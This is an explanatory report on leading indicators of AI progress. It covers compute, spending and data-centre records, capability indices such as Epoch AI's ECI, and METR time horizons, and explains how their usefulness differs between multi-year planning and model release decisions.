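# Leading Indicators of AI Progress for Multi-Year Planning and for Release Decisions

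## Why planning and release decisions need different indicators

Leading indicators of AI progress are measurements that change before the developments people want to anticipate. Governments, companies and research funders use them to estimate how capable AI will be years from now. They include the computing power used to train AI models, the models' scores on standard tests (benchmarks), the length of the tasks they can finish, expert forecasts, records of how people use AI at work, and tests for dangerous abilities. Developers use much the same evidence to decide whether to release a finished model.

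A *planning decision* is a choice whose effects last for years, such as funding a research programme, building data centres or writing a law. A *release decision* is a choice, made in days or weeks, about whether and how to deploy a particular model, either inside the company that trained it or to the public. An indicator that is useful for one can be nearly useless for the other, partly because the decisions concern different things and partly for statistical reasons.

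A ministry that plans electricity supply for data centres can spend half a year on its forecast and revise it every year after that, so a figure published once a year is good enough. The same figure is effectively useless to a developer with a finished model, which has customers waiting, rivals close behind, and only weeks to find out whatever it wants to know before release.

Planners need to assess the frontier, meaning the best that any developer's models can do, and it hardly matters to them which company reaches it. A developer deciding on a release needs to assess one model, with one set of safeguards, offered to particular users. Someone who judges the frontier correctly can still misjudge the model, because a system with an unremarkable average score may be unusually good at breaking into computers, and the release decision may depend on that ability.

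Plans are hard to undo, but planners can revise them, so someone who guessed wrongly about 2029 can correct the guess in 2027. A company that runs a released model on its own servers can switch it off, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. Errors in planning and release also differ in how quickly they do harm. If a planner assumes the wrong growth rate, the damage builds gradually, through idle capacity or outdated laws. A developer who misses a dangerous ability may do serious harm within days, much of it to outsiders, whereas one who delays a harmless model by a month mostly loses revenue.

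### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The vocabulary of leading indicators comes from economics. In the late summer of 1937, as the American recovery from the Great Depression collapsed, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body, which statistical series would best show when the recession would end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns drew up a list in six weeks, as Moore recounts in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* (1983). Recovery began in June 1938, and its first signs appeared in the series they had picked. *The Leading Indicator Approach to Economic Forecasting* (Klein and Moore, 1982) traces the official monthly publication of the indicator system back to 1961.

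Analysts at the Bureau date the peak of a business cycle to when the peaks in output, employment, income and trade cluster together, and the trough to when the troughs do, as Zarnowitz explains in *Cyclical Indicators* (1992). A series that turns with the cluster is a *coincident indicator*. One that usually turns before it is a *leading indicator*, and one that usually turns after it is a *lagging indicator*. The leading series on Moore's 1950 list included new orders for durable goods, stock prices and the average factory workweek. The coincident series included employment and industrial production, and the lagging series included bank rates on business loans and manufacturers' inventories.

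Leading series are also volatile. They mostly record flows and prices, which respond to brief disturbances as well as to the business cycle, while lagging series include large stocks that Zarnowitz describes as extremely smooth. One way to reduce the noise is to combine several series into a *composite index*. The statistician takes each series' monthly percentage change, rescales the changes so that the most volatile series does not dominate, averages them for each month, and adds up the averages over time.

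Moore chose his 1950 list from records that ended in 1938 and later tested it on the twelve turning points between 1948 and 1975. The leading group still led, on average, at every turn but the last. At peaks its average lead was twelve months, twice what the older record had suggested. But the leads ranged from six to twenty-one months, so an official who saw these series fall could expect a downturn without having much idea when it would come. At the November 1973 peak, the composite index of the same eight series turned four months after the economy did.

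Indicators can also give false signals, meaning that they move but the expected event does not follow. Moore's composite indexes fell during all six recessions of the period, and also in 1951–52, 1962–63 and 1966–67, when there was no recession. By that count, three of the nine declines were false alarms. The label is debatable, because growth slowed in all three periods, and a user interested in slowdowns would have counted the signals as correct. An indicator's false-signal rate therefore depends on which event the user chooses to predict.

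Data revisions cause a subtler problem. Statistical offices correct their first figures for months or years, and compilers change which series go into an index. A forecaster who tests an index on the corrected figures is therefore using information that nobody had at the time. When economists retested the American leading index on the figures available at each date, it forecast industrial production much worse than the corrected series had suggested. Later tests of the same kind found that the index had some predictive value, so the size of the loss is in dispute.

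Indicators also become less reliable over time. Mitchell and Burns had included inner tube production, which tracked the car market until manufacturers adopted tubeless tyres. Industrial production lagged at most business-cycle peaks between 1920 and 1937 but led at most of them between 1948 and 1981, a change that Zarnowitz thinks may reflect the shrinking share of workers in industry. Even within one period, whether an indicator leads or lags depends on what it is used to predict. Interest rates lag recessions because they keep rising after a recession has begun. They lead recoveries because their eventual fall makes borrowing cheaper, which helps bring on the next recovery.

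The analogy with AI is imperfect in an important way, because business cycles recur. Moore could test his list on twelve turning points, and some of the older records drew on fifteen earlier cycles. AI capability has so far moved in one direction, perhaps with some changes of pace, so nobody can check over a dozen repetitions whether spending on chips turns before test scores do. Calling an AI indicator "leading" therefore rests more on reasoning about causes (developers must buy the chips before they can train the model) than on a record of timing.

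An indicator with a long lead time does not necessarily have a long predictive horizon. *Lead time* is how long before an event its indicator moves. *Predictive horizon* is the furthest ahead that forecasts from the indicator still beat a simple baseline, such as assuming no change. Researchers find it by making forecasts from old data and comparing them with what followed. Moore's leading series turned about a year before peaks on average. But Moore reports that equations using such series had only some ability to forecast the *size* of changes in national product or industrial production, one or two quarters ahead.

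### Three sources of forecast error

A simple way to forecast an AI index is to multiply its recent yearly gain by the number of years ahead and add the result to today's reading. This forecast can go wrong in three ways. *Measurement noise* is error in today's reading, caused by which questions the test happened to contain or how the testers ran the model. It is as large for a forecast of next month as for one of 2030. *Random shocks*, such as an unexpected discovery or a failed training run, may move the index between now and the forecast date. *Trend error* occurs if the estimated growth rate is wrong or the actual rate changes.

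The last two have a well-developed theory in the study of technology costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the steady yearly change and n(t) is that year's shock. Shocks are permanent, so they accumulate. If a lucky year puts solar panels ahead of schedule, the next year starts from that better position rather than returning to the old trend. To measure how fast forecasts get worse, Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using only the data available at each date. They pooled the errors because single series, often only fifteen or twenty points long, were too short to answer the question.

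For this model the expected squared error τ years ahead, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) sets it out, is

K² (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation (the typical size) of one year's shock and m is the number of past yearly changes from which the forecaster estimated the growth rate. Both terms are easy to derive. The τ shocks still to come are independent, each with variance K², so together they contribute K²τ. The estimated growth rate is an average of m past changes, each with its own shock, so its variance is K²/m; the forecaster then multiplies that rate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ².

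The two terms are equal when τ = m. If a forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back, half of its expected squared error comes from the growth-rate term, and for longer forecasts the share is larger. Many AI series go back only two or three years, and planners want to forecast at least that far ahead.

Test scores need a further term for measurement noise. Write σ for the typical error of the reading, K for the typical shock in a year, and G for the typical error in the yearly growth rate. At a distance of h years the variance of the forecast error is then

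σ² + K²h + G²h²

Measured in the indicator's own units, the error from noise stays constant, the error from shocks grows with the square root of how far ahead the forecast looks, and the error from the trend grows in proportion to it. Forecasting four times as far ahead therefore doubles the error from shocks and quadruples the error from the trend.

The variances add up like this only if the three errors are independent and each year's shock is independent of the last, and neither condition quite holds. A latest reading that is too high also raises the estimated trend, so noise and trend error reinforce each other. Shocks in successive years may also be positively correlated. Farmer and Lafond found signs of this in their cost data and had to include correlated shocks in their model to match the errors they observed. Both kinds of dependence make the true error larger than the formula gives.

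### A worked example

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines, which meet in April 2024, to the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

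Over six weeks, 15 points a year comes to 1.7 points. For the leading models of 2026 Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals of roughly three points either way, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 points. So the reading is uncertain by more than the frontier gains in six weeks. Comparing two models is worse still, since each score has its own error: if those errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a typical error of 2.8 points, and the frontier needs more than two months to move that far. (Errors that both models share, because they took the same tests, would cancel and help somewhat.)

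Revisions to scores are of the same size. Between Epoch AI's two data sets, o4-mini's score rose from 144.9 to 146.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 140.5 to 143.0, although the models had not changed. The larger revision, 2.5 points, equals about two months of progress at the frontier.

Over three years, by contrast, the rate of progress matters more than the starting value. A rate of 15 points a year produces a gain of 45 points, while the pre-April 2024 rate of 8 points a year produces 24. The 21-point difference is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and a 2-point error in the starting value is trivial by comparison.

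The table applies the formula to these figures, in ECI points. It uses the difference between the two paces, 7 points a year, as the typical trend error. The shock of 3 points in a year is an assumption for illustration.

| Distance ahead | Gain at 15 points a year | Measurement noise | Shocks | Trend error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| One year | 15 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
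| Three years | 45 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Measurement noise accounts for 70% of the variance at six weeks and less than 1% at three years. On these numbers, trend error becomes larger than noise at about fifteen weeks. If testers halve the measurement noise by running more tasks more often, the combined error falls by nearly a third at six weeks but does not visibly change at three years. A planner therefore gets far more from evidence about whether the pace of progress will last.

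Epoch AI's 90% interval for the pace since April 2024 is 13 to 18 points a year, which implies a typical error of about 1.5 points a year, or 4.6 points over three years. The interval assumes that there has been one pace since then and that it will continue. It doesn't account for another break, so it doesn't show that 7 points a year is too pessimistic. Breaks are also hard to detect when they happen. Epoch AI dated this one using data that ran twenty months past it, and the 90% interval for the date still stretched from March 2023 to August 2024. Extending the older trend from April 2024 would have predicted a gain of about 14 points by December 2025, while the newer trend gives 26.

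The same thing could happen with a slowdown. In a later analysis, with data to September 2026, Epoch AI fits a line rising 14 points a year to frontier scores since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). It also draws a band that should contain the next frontier model's score nine times in ten. The band is about 6 points wide in mid-2025 and 10 points wide by January 2027. If progress had dropped back to 8 points a year right after the last model in the fit, in June 2026, the frontier would be about 3 points below the line by January 2027, but still just inside the band. Seven months into the slowdown, a planner could not yet prove it from the chart.

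The band may also be too narrow because Epoch AI's method treats each model's departure from the line as temporary, so shocks do not accumulate. Farmer and Lafond compared that treatment with a random walk, in which shocks do accumulate, using data on technology costs. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons. Whether AI scores behave like technology costs is an open question, but if they do, the band should widen faster than it does.

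Smoothness alone is not a good reason for planners to prefer slow series over jumpy ones. It is evidence that noise and shocks are small, but it has no bearing on whether the growth rate will hold. A three-year average of the ECI would look steady, but it would have hidden the change of April 2024 for longer. In economics, the smoothest series are the lagging ones, which turn only after a recession has begun.

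Even a trustworthy trend in a capability index may not apply to the work a planner cares about. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speed-up may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to verify, because the newer training methods suit tasks with checkable answers. A planner concerned with legal advice, for example, could have the right growth rate for the index and still misjudge how fast AI is improving at legal advice.

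### Early proposals for AI indicators

The first attempts at indicators for AI were lists of milestones, such as beating the champion at some game, passing the bar exam, or publishing a work of fiction. They were meant to make arguments about human-level machines more concrete and, if possible, to give early warning. Many of them turned out to be poor proxies for the abilities people had in mind. Chess programs reached mastery by search, without anything like general reasoning. A program called Racter was credited with a book by 1984, mostly as a stunt. These milestones were false signals in the sense defined above. Later proposals leaned towards measures of paid or useful work, such as the share of open requests on software projects that an AI system can resolve to the maintainers' satisfaction.

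*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) instead aimed to decide what forecasting research to do for AI safety and governance. It polled experts using the Delphi technique, a procedure for eliciting and pooling their opinions. Their highest priorities included the quality of performance measures, how to make forecasts guide action, and checking forecasts against outcomes, including forecasts that had only partly come due. The experts thought statistical methods were more promising than human judgement, which they considered a useful supplement.

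The essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines* comes closest to Morgenthau's list. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can replace people at a competitive cost in more than 95% of economic activity. It describes the slowest and fastest futures that its author can seriously argue for, and the observable differences between them. In the slow future, agents (systems that pursue a goal on their own for a long time) still disappoint well past 2030, and by 2035 AI matters about as much as the smartphone. In the fast future, reasoning models get better at questions without clear right answers, agents spread through ordinary workplaces, spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically, and at least one new technique as important as the reasoning models arrives each year. Most of these signs of the fast future should show major progress in 2025,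 and nearly all of them in 2026.

These indicators are useful for planning but not for a developer releasing a model next month, because each concerns the whole field and takes about a year to read. The essay admits that the indicator it ranks highest, how much AI is speeding up AI research, may be invisible to planners outside the leading laboratories.

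## Records of computing power, spending and energy

A company that wants to train a larger model must first raise money, order chips and find a building with enough electricity. Each step shows up in accounts, permits or satellite images, often years before the model exists, so these records have some of the longest lead times of any AI indicator. But planners ultimately want to know about capabilities. To predict those from these records, a forecaster has to assume that the chips will arrive and get power, that the developer will use them for training, and that training on that scale will produce a better model.

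### Lead times from investment to model

The early steps take longer for larger projects. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the time between planning a model and deploying it, depending on what the developer must obtain first.

| What the developer must obtain | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
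| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the lead time, though Epoch AI says it might add only four months. Investors who want to see returns before they pay for the next stage must therefore wait longer each time. On that reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as simple extrapolation suggests.

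The slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's spending. The forecast started from computing spending growing 2.2 times a year. OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The most useful of these lead times for a planner is the one for very large data centres. A site that draws a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, typically takes 2.1 years to build, but individual sites take anywhere from 1 to 3.6 years. Construction starts therefore share a weakness with the economic series that Moore tested, because they reliably come before the events they signal but the lead time varies widely.

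### Committed and announced capacity

In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new loads, nearly all of it for data centres. Texas's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classifies 311 gigawatts of the requests as phantom demand. Filing a request had been cheap, but speculative filings began to slow once Texas required a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the developer controlled the site.

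Signs that a project is real include control of the site, equipment on order, a signed agreement to connect to the grid, and a building under construction. A press release or a non-binding letter of intent doesn't commit anyone to building. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February the data firm Sightline Climate found up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 with no sign of construction, and 5 gigawatts being built. News outlets later confused the two kinds of evidence and turned Sightline's figures into the widely repeated claim that half of the American capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation.

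Knuhtsen and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reply that most of the missing capacity was never going to open in 2026, and that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Their forecast of how much capacity the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% over six months. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, and its stability doesn't show that it is accurate. But on either set of figures, most of the doubt concerns projects that nobody has started to build.

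Committed projects slip too, usually by less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) used permits and satellite images to forecast when the largest American data centers would open. It forecast that Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, would reach a gigawatt in February 2026. In early April the site had the computing power of 560,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), well under half of what it had by the following November, so it almost certainly missed the date. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was due to open its first phase in March 2026 and was running by mid-April, but its expected completion has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

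Some delays are much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power at Oracle's New Mexico campus for OpenAI to 2029, because the gas pipeline the campus depends on faced a full federal review. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed the campus for completion in 2028. The two trackers therefore disagree about whether one of the five largest planned sites will have any power by the end of 2028.

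### The current series

The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), Epoch AI's other trackers, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up spending from company results. IT power is the electrical capacity needed for the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Series | Latest reading | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | about 5×10²⁶ operations (largest known run, July 2026) | 5× a year since 2020 |
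| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | | 2.5× a year since 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | | 1.49× a year since 2023 |
| Largest data centre, computing power | 1.5 million H100 equivalents (November 2026) | doubles every 7 months |
| Largest data centre, IT power | 1,037 megawatts (November 2026) | doubles every 10 months |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | over $210 billion (third quarter of 2026) | up 84% in a year |

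The spending and chip series roughly agree. The four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026), and in October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, an increase of nearly 80%. Multiplying that growth by the yearly gain in performance per dollar gives about 2.7 times as much new computing power, close to the 2.5 measured from chip sales. The match is only approximate because capital spending also pays for buildings and a shortage has raised the price of memory chips.

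A change in planned spending does not always reflect a change in demand. The companies' combined guidance for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to as much as $745 billion in July, then slipped in October, when Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft made the cut because of late delivery of capacity it had ordered from other companies.

Power records understate the growth in computing, because newer equipment gets more computing from each watt. Computing doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3 times a year, while power capacity doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3 times a year. Computing per watt therefore grows about 1.4 times a year. Energy use is also lower than power capacity implies, since sites do not run at full load all the time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's total power draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York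 state.

Epoch AI's estimates of IT power at single sites are rough, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times in five. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, ranks first at 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second at 946, but with errors of that size the true order could easily be the reverse.

Construction starts, like most leading indicators, are volatile. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) counts 8.4 gigawatts of American data center starts in the third quarter of 2026, down 28% from the record second quarter. Starts then reached 4.6 gigawatts in October, the second-highest monthly total so far, which makes it too early to call the third-quarter drop a downturn. Total capacity under construction is steadier, at 58 gigawatts, compared with 65 gigawatts already operating.

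### Effective compute

Researchers keep finding better training methods, so reaching a given level of performance takes fewer operations each year. *Effective compute* combines this with the growth in hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer uses 5 times as many operations as last year, and each operation achieves as much as 3 did last year, effective compute has grown 15-fold.

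Analysts can work out physical compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. Algorithmic efficiency they have to infer from how well models perform, and the answers differ widely. A 2025 comparison by John Crox, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports, uses a gain of 3.0 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about 6 times, using capability scores from the method behind the ECI. They assume that

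C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F the number of operations used to train it, k the return on extra compute and b the quality of the methods. To find k they need models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same methods, so that b stays fixed. They had three such families, all from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with an average k of 0.168. With k in hand they calculated b for the frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Holding C constant, log F can then fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year, and e^1.77 is about 6.

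The weak point is the division by k. Data from LLaMA 3.1 alone give a k of 0.12 and an efficiency gain of 20 times a year (95% interval 7 to 50), compared with 4 times a year from LLaMA 2. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. Their central estimate also rises from 6 to 9 when they track the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

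A gain of 3 times a year compounds to 27 times over three years, and a gain of 6 times a year compounds to 216 times. This eightfold difference equals about fifteen months of growth in training compute. A gain of 20 times a year would compound to 8,000 times over the same period.

If both trends continue, the disagreement matters less to a planner than it might appear. In the equation above, training compute that grows 5 times a year adds 0.168 × log 5, or 0.27, to the capability score each year, and better methods add 0.30. The sum is close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues observe at the frontier. A family with a lower k gives a higher estimate for methods, so the total barely changes, but the analyst credits less of past progress to hardware.

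That division becomes important if hardware growth slows. Suppose growth in training compute fell from 5 times a year to 2.5, the pace of chip sales. With the average k, capability would then grow about a fifth more slowly. The slowdown would be a seventh with LLaMA 3.1's values and nearly a quarter with LLaMA 2's. These estimates are probably too low, since researchers with less compute can run fewer experiments and so find fewer improvements in method.

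### The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020

Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 report, Biological Anchors, shows how a bad efficiency estimate can distort a forecast. Cotra set out to estimate when developers could train a transformative AI system. She projected how fast effective compute would grow and took a weighted average of several guesses at how much such a system would need, some based on the computing capacity of the human brain. Dividing the gap between available and required compute by the growth rate gave a date centred on the 2050s.

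Companies' willingness to spend and the falling price of computation both came out close to Cotra's projections, so she more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. She left out the lengthening of training runs, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates at a factor of about 1.4 a year. Her serious error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she projected to improve by about 30% a year, compared with a tripling each year in Crox's comparison. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243, a 65-fold difference.

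Cotra relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition programs. The best program of 2019 matched the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 program, with about 44 times fewer operations, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress, reasoning that nobody could optimise directly for a transformative system that did not yet exist. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this component than on any other.

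An error in projected efficiency growth can shift a forecast date by years, even if the other projections are good. If effective compute has to grow a millionfold, and physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, as in Crox's comparison, that takes about nine years with efficiency improving by a factor of 1.3 a year. With efficiency improving by a factor of 3.0 a year, it takes just under six.

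The case is better evidence about the forecast's inputs than about its predicted date. Astral Codex Ten judges that date, in the 2050s, to be about twenty years too late, but only by comparison with current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. No one has confirmed how much compute such a system needs, so a forecaster with perfect growth rates could still predict the wrong year.

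### Gaps in the compute record

OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, its previous flagship model, released about six months earlier, though it has published neither figure. GPT-5 still scores higher on the scale of Ho and colleagues, at 2.65 compared with 2.09, a gap as large as a typical year of progress at the frontier. The two models seem to depart from the pattern of earlier years, when training compute and capability rose together.

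The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that developers now get more of their gains after the initial training. They refine the model for particular tasks, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they let it compute for longer before it answers. The computing before an answer takes place each time someone uses the model, so a count of training operations doesn't include it.

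The number of chips a company has doesn't determine the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company could therefore double its largest run using chips it already has, or buy more chips and use them only to serve customers.

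The public record of training compute has also fallen behind. In July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had released a year earlier. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would by then have used about 2.5×10²⁷ operations. A run may have reached that size, but the leading developers of 2026 do not publish the figures needed to confirm it, so the best-known trend in the field rests mostly on older models.

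### Uses in planning and in release decisions

Planners can rely on these records most when they are planning for computing capacity itself. A utility, for example, needs to know which sites have equipment on order and a signed grid connection, but not how good the models of 2028 will be. It can expect many of these sites to open several months late.

For planners concerned with capability, construction records are more useful for setting upper bounds. If the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 6 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest by then to be Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. Sites of this size usually take about two years to build, so little time remains for an unknown rival site to appear by that date. Developers can get round this limit by spreading a training run over several sites, but total chip production still caps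 its size.

Chip supply will become a tighter limit as the leading developers take a larger share of it. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five largest developers were using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about two-fifths of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered. OpenAI's use had quadrupled within the year. If all five grew at that pace while the world's stock grew 2.5 times a year, they would need every AI chip in existence after about two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that well before then, their growth would depend much more closely on total chip production.

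Longer training runs and higher spending may also stop adding to growth. Training runs could reach a full year in length around 2029, and developers are unlikely to let them run longer. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then require borrowing, outside investors or cash reserves. All these limits apply to physical compute. Better methods could still raise capability after hardware growth had slowed, but efficiency estimates vary so widely that the size of the gain is very uncertain.

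A developer about to release a model can learn very little from these records. A new data centre may serve customers or run many small jobs, so its opening does not mean that a stronger model is coming. The developer knows exactly how much compute it used for its own model, and some laws cover models based on that number, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 but was probably trained with less compute, so if OpenAI had set the depth of its safety testing by training compute, it would probably have tested GPT-4.5 more thoroughly.

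## Benchmark indices and task time horizons

Computing power and spending are inputs that predict ability only loosely, so planners also need direct measurements of what models can do. Benchmarks provide such measurements, but a benchmark can distinguish two models only while both get some of its questions right and some wrong, and few benchmarks stay in that range for long.

The history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from genetics to international law, is typical of benchmarks, as Lee describes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). When researchers published it in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and the older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. The leading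 models since 2024 all score between 88% and 93%, where the differences may be due to chance, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score. MMLU has reached *saturation*, the point at which scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes the best models.

MMLU scores rose by 42.5 points in the three years to 2023 and by 3.8 points in the next two. A planner who took this flattening for a slowdown in AI progress would have been wrong, because the ECI was rising faster during those two years. Switching to a harder test doesn't solve the problem. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in early 2025, rose from 13.4% to 44.7% by April 2026, but those two scores don't show whether this was more or less progress than the gain on MMLU.

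### How a capability index links tests

A capability index puts both gains on one scale by estimating the difficulty of every test along with the ability of every model. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model 4 units above it scores 98%. The gains shrink as the score approaches 100%, which is how the equation accounts for saturation.

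Old and new models rarely take the same tests, so comparing them requires other models that took both the old tests and the new ones. Suppose an old test and a newer, harder one both have a slope of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the old test, so its ability is 0. A middle model scores 88% on the old test, which puts its ability at 2, and 12% on the new one, which puts the new test's difficulty at 4. A recent model scores 50% on the new test, so its ability is also 4. The recent model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common. This result depends entirely on the middle model, whose scores were neither at the floor nor at the ceiling of either test.

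A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because those models add little information about how the benchmarks compare.

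The units are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the older benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI then rescales the results for the ECI. A score of 150 therefore has meaning only in comparison with other scores on the same scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps a version of the index for its own models.

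The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the roughly straight upward line that Ho and colleagues found is not an assumption of the method. They also checked the index against an outside measure, the time horizons described below. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models with known horizons and tested it on the rest. Ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark among the 18 with enough data.

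The main weakness of benchmark indices is that they assume one number can describe a model. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern. These differences partly average out for a planner who tracks all frontier models, but not for a developer releasing one model.

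When nearly every model scores close to zero, as can happen on the newest and hardest tests, the scores give little information about how far the test's difficulty exceeds the models' abilities. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests. The estimates stabilize only once some models begin to do well.

### How METR measures time horizons

An index that combines many benchmarks covers a broad range of abilities, but its score has no natural unit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, accepts narrower coverage so that it can measure ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's *50% time horizon*, which is the time people typically take to finish the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

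METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, ranging from questions that take a few seconds to projects that take about 30 hours. METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For 29% of the tasks, it lacks usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

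Each model next attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve to the results. In the notation of METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

p = σ(β (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β (log h − log t) must equal log 4, and solving for t gives

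80% time horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The ratio between them is about 10, which equals 4^(1/β) when β is about 0.6. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent evidence. Extra successes on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because they flatten the curve.

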